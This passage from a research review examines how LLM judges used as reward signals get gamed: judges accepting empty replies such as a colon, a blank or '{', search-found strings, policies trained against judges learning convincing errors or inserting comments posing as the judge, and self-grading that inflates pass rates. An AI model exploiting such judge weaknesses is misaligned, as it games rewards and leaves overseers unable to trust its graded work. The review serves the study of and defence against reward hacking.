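The last two columns show how well each judge handles ordinary answers. Five of the researchers labelled 500 real answers by majority vote, and κ (Cohen's kappa) measures each judge's agreement with their labels beyond chance. VerifyBench is a public test for judges that are given a reference answer.

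If "stronger" means frontier commercial models, these results contradict the hypothesis that stronger judges are more vulnerable. On average, the three commercial judges accepted 6% to 15% of the empty replies, while three of the four open judges accepted 67% to 81%. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted about as few as GPT-4o and Claude.

But a policy in training settles on whichever of the ten replies works best instead of using them all equally, and by that measure the commercial judges look less safe. Claude accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted no reply on more than 31.0% of them. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time and o1 accepted it 37.3% of the time, but the best reply against Qwen2.5-7B worked only 25.4% of the time. Which replies worked also depended on the dataset. Claude never accepted the blank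 space on the Multi-subject questions.

Other phrases also produced false positives. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short phrases for ones similar in meaning to the three English openings, and tested six of the matches on GPT-4o. These produced an average false-positive rate of 26.3% on GSM8K, compared with 21.5% for the original ten replies.

### Larger, more accurate and easier to fool

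If "stronger" means larger within a family, the Qwen results support the hypothesis. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised agreement with humans from 0.80 to 0.88 and the false-positive rate from 12.6% to 66.8%. The LLaMA results support it only weakly. The larger judge agreed with humans more (0.81 against 0.73) and accepted slightly more empty replies overall, but it accepted fewer on NaturalReasoning (76.6% against 83.0%). Both LLaMA judges accepted so many empty replies that there was little room for a difference.

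Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the false-positive rate rose and fell as size increased. It was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that judge's agreement with humans was only 0.10, so it barely worked as a judge. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. Comparing only the 3-billion and 7-billion judges would suggest that larger judges are safer.

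Accuracy doesn't explain the final rise in how often judges were fooled. The judges with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters agreed with humans equally well (0.88), but the 14-billion judge was much harder to fool than the 72-billion one. On the harder version of VerifyBench, the 72-billion judge was even slightly less accurate than the 7-billion one (78.3% against 80.2%).

An answer that is just a colon has no headings or bullet points, so format preference, the mechanism proposed in the hypothesis, can't be the cause here either. Larger judges may be easier to game for a different reason.

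### Does the judge solve the question itself?

Zhao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of the Qwen curve. The smallest judge compares the candidate's answer with the reference literally and rejects anything that looks different. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, a judge can detect a loose similarity in meaning but can't check it properly, so it accepts too much. At 7 and 14 billion, it compares carefully. The largest judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference. If those two match, the judges reply YES, whatever the candidate wrote. Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw Claude 4 do this, but rarely other models.

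Removing the question from the prompt would test this explanation, because the judge would have nothing to solve. So would asking the judge to reason step by step, which should encourage it to solve the question. Zhao and colleagues tried both with the two Qwen judges. In the step-by-step version, they also sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten replies, in percent.

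| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, step by step | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 0.7 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 34.6 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | 23.9 |
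| Average | 66.8 | 11.6 | 50.9 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 40.4 |

Removing the question cut the larger judge's rate of accepting empty replies on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, as the explanation predicts. On the mathematical benchmarks, the larger judge was then no easier to fool than the smaller one. But removing the question also leaves the judge with just two short texts to compare, which makes a mismatch easy to spot whether or not the judge had been solving the question before. And on NaturalReasoning, the larger judge still accepted half of the empty replies even though it had no question to solve.

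The separate benchmarks support the explanation better than the overall results do. Overall, the larger judge accepted the empty reply less often when it reasoned step by step (50.9%, down from 66.8%), while the smaller judge accepted it much more often (40.4%, up from 12.6%). But on GSM8K and MATH, where the judges had the best chance of solving the problems, reasoning raised the rate for both. The smaller judge's rate fell from 87.6% on GSM8K's school arithmetic to 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on olympiad problems, as one would expect if it accepted the reply whenever it could solve the problem.

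The LLaMA judges behaved similarly when they reasoned. The 8-billion-parameter judge had rates of 77.9% on GSM8K, 42.5% on MATH and about 8% on AIME, while the 70-billion-parameter judge had rates of 96.7%, 82.8% and about 57%. In both families, the larger judge had the higher rate on all three benchmarks. A judge that has seen the reference may steer its working towards it, so these rates could be higher than the share of problems it could solve unaided.

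The explanation works less well when judges answer immediately, as they did in the main experiment. With the standard prompt, LLaMA3-8B accepted 82.0% of the empty replies on AIME. It can't have solved that many olympiad problems without first reasoning in writing, and when it had room to do so, its acceptance rate dropped to about 8%. Something else must have produced the immediate acceptances, perhaps a tendency to say YES.

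Being able to solve a question also isn't enough to make a judge ignore the candidate's reply. o1, which reasons before it answers, should be able to solve nearly all of GSM8K, but it accepted only 17.6% of the empty replies there. Claude's acceptance rate rose with difficulty, from 4.7% on GSM8K to 28.2% on AIME, when it should have fallen if Claude accepted empty replies because it had solved the questions itself. How often a capable judge makes this mistake probably depends on how its developers trained it.

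Results from other experiments are also mixed. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. The problem almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. This supports the idea that judges consult their own answer even when told to use the reference. However, the judges in Zhao's experiment neglected the candidate answer rather than the reference.

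*Which Loopholes Get Found?* provides the clearest evidence that self-solving can't be the full explanation. Its prompt for Qwen2.5-7B left out the question, but the judge still accepted an answer consisting only of an opening brace, "{", on 69% of 471 mathematics problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. With Zhao's no-question prompt, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems and none of the GSM8K ones. The two experiments used different problems, and the prompt in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* asked whether the two answers were mathematically equivalent and let the judge write an explanation first. These differences changed the result by more than the tenfold increase in size did in Zhao's main experiment. Leaving out the question is therefore not a dependable defence, and a published false-positive rate applies to a judge only with the prompt used to measure it.

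### Retraining on truncated answers

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair the judges by training them further. They started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. These sentences usually describe what needs to be done, such as finding the median of some donations, without doing any of it. They labelled all these sentences NO and checked that none matched the ten test replies.

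Training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined set produced two judges, called Master-RMs. On average, the smaller one accepted 0.1% of the empty replies and the larger one 0.8%. The highest acceptance rate for a single reply on a single benchmark was 2.9% for the smaller judge and 5.4% for the larger. These results cover only the ten fixed replies.

A judge can get a low false-positive rate by rejecting nearly everything. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such judges, mentions a 7-billion-parameter reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The Master-RMs do not seem to have this problem. The smaller one's agreement with humans was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the model it was built from, and its accuracy on VerifyBench rose from 89.1% to 94.5%.

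Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples rather than the truncated ones. An earlier judge, trained from the same 7-billion Qwen model on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1% of the empty replies, down from 12.6% before training. Adding the truncated answers reduced this to 0.1%. They made more difference in the worst case, a blank space submitted as the answer to NaturalReasoning questions, which the earlier judge accepted 11.5% of the time and the Master-RM 0.1%. The verdicts in the original examples came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts two-thirds of empty replies. The earlier judge didn't learn to do the same, probably because those examples contained few empty replies.

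Not all training as a judge has this effect. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* compared a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the model it was trained from. The trained judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. Only the trained judge's prompt included the question, which may account for part of the gap. The comparison still suggests that a judge can become both more accurate and easier to fool without getting larger.

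The same experiment included xVerify, a 0.5-billion-parameter judge that its developers had trained specifically to check answers. It accepted each of the 14 empty or misleading replies on at most 0.4% of problems and was 98.5% accurate on ordinary answers. A general-purpose model of that size was useless as a judge in Zhao's experiment, so the right training can matter far more than size. xVerify replies with one of two fixed labels. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges that classify answers have stayed robust to simple tricks, while judges that generate a written verdict have accepted them in up to 77.9% of cases.

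### What a search can find

A judge's resistance to a fixed list of replies may give little protection against an attacker who searches for one that works. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) submitted the same reply to all 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. The judge compared it with a real answer from GPT-4 Turbo each time, so a judge working properly would never have picked the constant reply.

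With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, replies that only praised themselves, repeated for every prompt, won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing won 76.8%, and an automated search for a better version raised this to 86.5%. The benchmark corrects these win rates for length.

Against open judges, the designed reply at first won only 2.9% of comparisons with Llama-3 8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama-3 70B. After the search, it won 95.4% and 95.1%, respectively.

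The results before the search support the hypothesis if "stronger" means frontier commercial models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the open models were less vulnerable because they were worse at following instructions, including those in the reply. But the researchers seem to have developed the reply with GPT-4 in mind, which may explain part of the gap. The results after the search can't show which kind of judge is more vulnerable, because the search ran for 8,192 steps against the Llama judges and only 384 against GPT-4.

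Size made little difference. The designed reply's win rate was slightly lower with the 70-billion-parameter judge than with the 8-billion-parameter judge before the search, and practically the same afterwards. Zheng and colleagues still suggest that larger judges may be more susceptible, because the reply shifted the larger judge's probabilities more when they changed the order of the answers.

Searching for strings that fool a judge also works when the judge has a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports a search among the tokens a judge was likely to produce. The strings it found pushed the false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper limit, since more realistic additions to an answer reached 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen or Gemma. Even so, two judges with very different rates on Zhao's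 list might be equally easy to fool for someone who can search for strings.

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), however, found in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that smaller judges were more vulnerable than larger ones to text addressed to the judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that such text reversed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts by commercial language-model judges but 77.3% of those by an open 4-billion-parameter model.

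### Judges from 2026

All the judges in Zhao's main experiment are now old, and newer ones reject most replies without content, with some exceptions. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested two open models released in 2026, giving each the reference answer but not the question. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the 471 problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other twelve strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems, but "{" on 84.7%.

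A developer who tested the second model only with Zhao's ten replies might have thought it safe, because "{" was not among them. Averaging over the 14 strings would also have hidden the problem, because the model rejected nearly all the others. In training, one such string is enough for a policy to exploit the judge, if the policy ever produces it. The larger of the two models was easier to fool. Both come from the same developer, but they belong to different generations, so size is an unlikely explanation.

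Empty replies also worked poorly on open judges in a different task. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) asked judges whether a simulated attack on a computer system had succeeded. One-token replies of the kind Zhao studied changed the verdict in at most 20% of cases, and they never changed the verdicts of three of the five judges.

The closest test of a current commercial judge used answers with some content. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges*, Liu (2026) wrote candidate answers containing the correct number, then a few random letters, then an explicit final answer that was wrong. Liu instructed the judge to grade only the final answer, and submitted each of 200 candidates with and without a colon after the random letters.

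GPT-6 Sol accepted none of these answers, with or without the colon, in the 196 cases for which Liu obtained all the verdicts. The other judge was Jev, a "decision model" that chooses from a list of options and gives probabilities without writing any text. With one version of the grading instructions, the colon raised Jev's false-positive rate from 1% to 26%. This happened only when the software had sorted the request's fields alphabetically, which put the candidate's answer before the question. With the fields in their original order, Jev rejected every wrong answer.

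Jev passed all of Liu's basic checks in both orders, correctly judging at least 95% of plain right and wrong answers, so this weakness did not show in its accuracy. But every candidate contained the correct number, so Liu's result is weak evidence of how Jev or GPT-6 Sol would judge a reply with no answer in it.

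## Reinforcement learning against small and large judges

Wang trained two small policies on school arithmetic against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to compare the judges under training instead of on fixed replies. Wang measured how soon and how thoroughly the policies learned to fool each judge. In all three families with more than one size of judge, the larger judge was harder to fool. This contradicts the hypothesis that stronger judges are more vulnerable to gaming, if "stronger" means larger.

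### How the policies trained

The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Wang first trained them on 2,000 worked solutions, after which they solved 33% and 61% of the held-out problems, respectively. Wang then trained them on 5,473 other problems with the judge's score as the only reward. The judges had no access to the correct answers, and their parameters stayed fixed.

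The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer with the others in its group, and an answer with reward r gets an advantage

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The advantage sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate what reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

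Because of the division, an accepted answer counts for more when the judge accepts few others. If a judge scores accepted answers 1 and the rest 0, a single accepted answer in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.5. When the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore has the most influence on hard questions.

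Wang's judges gave scores between 0 and 1, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to "Yes" and "No". Even when all eight answers to a problem are wrong and the judge rejects them all, their scores differ slightly, and GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring ones. The smaller policy got about 22% of its practice answers right at first. If its errors were independent, all eight answers would be wrong on 14% of problems. The true share was probably higher because some problems are harder than others.

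Wang's main measure was the fooled fraction h, the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible. The onset is the first training step at which h reaches a threshold, either 0.3 or 0.5, and is still at or above it at the next measurement. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Wang also measured each judge's AUC before training, the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

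### Two accounts of what makes a judge easy to fool

According to the gap account, a judge's vulnerability to gaming depends on how much stronger or weaker it is than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". According to the judge account, the judge's quality determines how fast and how far a policy can fool it, whatever the policy's ability.

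Training one policy against several judges can't show whether a judge's resistance to gaming depends on its own quality (the judge account) or on its lead over the policy (the gap account). A 7-billion-parameter judge is usually better than a 3-billion one and also further ahead of the policy, so both accounts predict that it will be harder to game. Wang therefore trained two policies against the same judges, which allows a mediocre judge far ahead of a weak policy to be compared with a good judge only a little ahead of a better policy. The gap account predicts that the mediocre judge will be harder to game, while the judge account predicts the opposite.

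Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a model in which either account can be true. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an attacker, each with a skill rating like those in chess. The guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_attacker − E_guard)/400)).

Each rating depends on the model's general ability, to a degree that varies by game. If ability helps both sides equally, only the gap in ability between them matters. If it helps only the guard, the attacker's ability doesn't matter and the judge account holds. Engels and colleagues found something close to the second case in a debate game on factual questions, where more capable models were better judges but no better at debating. In a game where the attacker had to hide a flaw in a computer program, ability helped attackers more than guards. So the answer for arithmetic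 may not hold for other tasks.

### The larger judges held out better

Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, running each two to four times. The last two columns of the table show what share of the policy's held-out answers the judge accepted at step 150 and what share were correct.

| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Onset (step at which h reaches 0.3) | Plateau | Accepted | Correct |
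|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.975 | 100% | 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.816 | 91% | 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.374 | 58% | 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.834 | 91% | 11% |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.673 | 88% | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.989 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.853 | 94% | 21% |
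| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.965 | 99% | 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.654 | 90% | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.414 | 78% | 61% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.802 | 93% | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.980 | not recorded | 47% |

The plateau against the 0.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 0.975 to 0.816 to 0.374 as the Qwen2.5 judge grew. The differences in the other two families were smaller, at 0.16 for Llama and 0.14 for OLMo-2, and the error range for OLMo-2 just reaches zero. The two judges in each of these families also come from different releases, so they differ in more than size.

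The last two columns test the hypothesis directly, because they show how much the share of answers the judge accepts exceeds the share the held-out check marks correct. Before training, the Qwen judges, from smallest to largest, accepted 35, 24 and 14 percentage points more of the smaller policy's answers than were correct. After 150 steps, this excess had grown by 56, 42 and 11 points, to 91, 66 and 25. It also grew less with the larger judge in the Llama family (31 points against 53) and in the OLMo-2 family (47 against 69).

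By one measure, the larger judges did slightly worse. The false-positive rate rose by 48 percentage points for the larger Llama judge and 46 for the smaller one, and by 62 and 56 points for the larger and smaller OLMo-2 judges. However, the smaller judges had accepted over 40% of wrong answers from the start, so their rates had less room to rise. The policy also deteriorated more when trained against the smaller judges, which gave them more wrong answers to accept. The false-positive rate doesn't reflect that harm because it is calculated only over wrong answers.

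The effect of judge size varied by model family. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. This range is wider than the gap between the small and large judges within either Llama or OLMo-2. Both policies were Qwen models, so the Qwen judge may have had an advantage in judging their answers. Repeating the experiment with Llama policies would test this.

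### What got past the judges

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted an answer that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, which is fairly typical of the answers that fooled these judges. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that an automatic check had marked as wrong. In 127 of them, the first error was a faulty plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. In 54 it was an arithmetic slip, and in 28 a misread quantity. Most of the other 11 were correct or defensible answers that the check had misjudged. None of the 220 was an empty reply of the kind that Zhao and colleagues studied. Arithmetic slips were about as common in the answers that fooled the large Qwen judge as in those that fooled the small one.

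Format preference seems to have played a minor part. Accepted wrong answers were shorter than rejected ones with every judge except Qwen3, where the two were about equally long, so the policies were not exploiting a preference for long answers. The Llama 3B judge did show signs of a format effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy stopped marking its final answer with the four hash signs it had learned and wrote "The answer is" instead, a common Llama style. In one run, that judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format, compared with 81% in the old one. Wang did not rewrite the same answers in both formats, so the wrong answers may also have differed in other ways.

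Wang also showed a Llama judge the answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. The fraction that fooled the Llama judge too was at most 0.05 for answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, and 0.07 to 0.36 for those that had fooled the two larger ones, though some of the answers behind the higher figures were actually correct. A policy that trains against a better judge may therefore learn to write errors that convince judges in general, which would make a second judge less useful as a check.

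### Testing the gap account

Before running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two pairs of policy-judge combinations for which the accounts make opposite predictions. The first pair compares the 0.5-billion policy and the 3-billion judge with the 1.5-billion policy and the 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge is further ahead of its policy in both size and skill. It has 6.3 times as many parameters as its policy, compared with 4.9 times for the 7-billion judge. Wang measured the skill gap as logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). The gap was 2.40 for the first combination and 1.49 for the second.

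The 3-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction reached 0.5 at about step 26, compared with step 90 for the 7-billion judge, and its plateau was twice as high (0.82 against 0.41). According to the gap account, it should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge. The smaller judge was also fooled sooner in the second pair, where the 1.5-billion judge, with a skill gap of 1.76, reached 0.5 at step 19 and the 3-billion judge, with a gap of 0.99, reached it at step 37.

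The skill gap is an odd measure because it compares the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the policy's ability to solve problems. Wang had not recorded how well most of the judges could solve the problems themselves. But ranking the two pairs by parameter ratio gives the same order, so the result doesn't depend on this definition.

Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between plateau and skill gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The plateau results favour the judge account, but 12 combinations are too few to separate it formally from the gap account. For a given policy, the skill gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so with only two policies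 the two measures are almost the same. Adding policies would therefore help separate the accounts more than adding judges would.

AUC doesn't fully explain the plateaus either. Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 3B had almost the same AUC against the smaller policy (0.842 and 0.844), but their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.82.

In 11 of the combinations the judge was at least as large as the policy, so they provide little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, the case that most worries proponents of the gap account. Wang added one combination with a smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B, against the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy fooled this judge about as quickly and deeply as it fooled Qwen2.5 1.5B, with no sign of an extra effect from the gap. But the smaller judge could solve about as many problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%), and the plateau for Qwen2.5 1.5B was already close to the maximum,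 which left little room for a deeper effect to show.

### Whether the policies learned any arithmetic

No combination improved accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points on average at any stage of training. Accuracy ended where it began with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and fell with weaker judges, in the worst case from 33% to 2%. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model trains on its own verdicts.

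The training recipe might have been too weak to teach anything, so Wang repeated it with the correct answers, instead of a judge, determining the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress under the judges can't be attributed to them.

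Accuracy on the practice problems suggested more improvement than the held-out test did. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%. The policies wrote their practice answers with some randomness, but on the held-out test they always chose the most likely next token. Wang tested the step-50 policies from four of the combinations with rising accuracy. On the held-out problems, their accuracy with randomness had also risen, by 12 to 23 points, but their accuracy without it had barely changed. The policies had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers they already favoured, which is useful to someone who samples a single answer at random but isn't a new ability.

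The experiment covers one task, one prompt and one training recipe, which lacked the usual penalty for drifting far from the original policy. The judges gave their verdict in a single token, without reasoning first. All the judges were small open models, so the results are not direct evidence about frontier commercial judges.

### A weakened judge and a stronger policy

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used much more capable models and a judge that could reason. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each answer, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favour.

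Unlike Wang's policies, this one improved at first. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded for matching the correct answer, and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

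To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the same model's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to fool this judge much faster, which agrees with Wang's finding that better judges take longer to fool. The judge's size and training didn't change, so they can't explain the difference. But weakening the judge also widened the gap between it and the policy. Because the experiment used only one policy, the result could be due to either the judge's own ability or that gap.

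The policy learned to fool the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. This is the only result here that compares pairwise and pointwise judging under training.

Kenton and colleagues mainly aimed to help the weaker judge by adding a critic, which argued that the policy's solution was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. With the weakened judge, letting the policy reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of the normal judge with a critic. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win by writing at length. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and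 the judge checked the critic's claims.

### Larger policies and larger reward models

A more capable policy did not consistently fool the same judge more, as it should if the gap in capability between policy and judge mattered most. In Wang's experiments, the larger policy was slower to fool the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and, after correction for misread answers, reached the same plateau as the smaller one against the 7-billion-parameter judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern of gaming across policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in open-ended training on medical questions. Changing the judge mattered far more, since a more accurate one gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits, though it did not end the gaming.

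An older experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggests the same conclusion. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to define the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised policies against these smaller models.

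True quality first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, which is a measure of how much the policy's answers have changed. For best-of-N selection, true quality followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it followed

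R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly gaming cancels it. Both changed smoothly with reward model size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, but β was smaller for larger reward models, so a policy could train for longer against a larger one before quality began to fall. More training data also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment did not produce an explicit law for this effect.

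Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model to almost the same extent, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger one to exploit it faster. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. This resembles Wang's finding about AUC. The agreement is only loose support, though, because these reward models learned to score answers from 90,000 labelled comparisons, whereas Wang's judges were general-purpose models following a prompt.

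### When the more accurate judge is easier to exploit

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best counterexample to the idea that accuracy protects a judge from gaming. A rule-based program first checked each answer from the policy, Qwen2.5 7B. A judge then checked the answers the program rejected. The judge was shown the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer was equivalent.

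Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge further on examples of good verdicts. On the difficult cases left over by the program, the improved judge accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. When a policy was trained against this judge, its reward surged after about 450 steps, while its scores from GPT-4o, an independent check, fell. The policy had learned to write a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. The policy trained against the original judge did not exploit it, and reached a higher best average score on mathematics tests (57.3% against 55.6%).

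The two judges were the same size, so this result supports the hypothesis only in the sense that "stronger" means more accurate. Format preference can't explain the result, just as it can't explain Zhao's result with empty replies.

Huang and colleagues also tested larger judges on fixed bad answers. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 1.2% of them on average, and a mathematics-specialised version of the same size accepted 12.0%. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, the general version accepted 66.8% of empty replies. Huang and colleagues used different bad answers, left the question out of the prompt and let the judge reason before its verdict, so the gap between 1.2% and 66.8% is further evidence of how much the set-up affects acceptance rates.

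It is puzzling that the original judge survived training, because it also accepted 23.6% of answers made only of symbols. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find its weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a more precise explanation and tests it. The explanation rests on how many rewards a type of bad answer collects per step, called its exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

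In that experiment the policy wrote 256 answers per step. If 2% of them were a lone "{", the improved judge, which accepted it on 63% of problems, would reward it about 3.2 times per step. The original judge, which accepted it on 13%, would reward it about 0.7 times. No pattern with an exposure (expected rewards per step) below 1.9 took hold in the main runs. When the researchers trained the same starting policies against both judges, the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original judge in one of three.

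Exposure correctly identified the first pattern that a policy exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's false-positive rate alone did so in only six. The untouched policy gave these bad answers so rarely that the researchers had to plant them through earlier training, so the experiment tests how a flaw spreads better than it tests how often a policy discovers one.

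Policies exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on easy ones, which it usually solved. An accepted bad answer had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, as the GRPO formula predicts when few other answers earn a reward.

These results suggest that the policy plays a different role from the one in the gap account. At first, the outcome depends on whether the policy happens to write something the judge wrongly accepts, which need not be related to its overall ability. Later, the judge's errors matter more, because once one bad pattern fills most of a group, only a pattern the judge accepts even more often can displace it, as happened in several runs. This greater role for the judge's errors later in training might explain why AUC tracked the plateau more clearly than the onset in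 Wang's experiment, though with 12 combinations that difference could also be chance.

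## Self-play that makes wrong answers more convincing

Some developers train a model on its verdicts on its own answers, because this requires neither human labels nor a second model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Chenyu Zhou tried this with open Qwen3 models on school arithmetic. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Larger Qwen judges accepted fewer of the wrong answers than the model itself did, but still accepted most of them.

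### How the model trained on its own verdicts

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 practice questions and graded them from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Zhou paired passing answers with failing answers to the same question, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Two rounds produced the result above. The held-out check compared the model's final answers with the known ones for all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. In three runs with different random seeds, the pass rate rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938, and accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

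A model that grades itself could raise its pass rate just by becoming a more lenient judge. To check for this, Zhou had the untrained model grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 test questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers had become more convincing. In control runs, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts and not from DPO itself.

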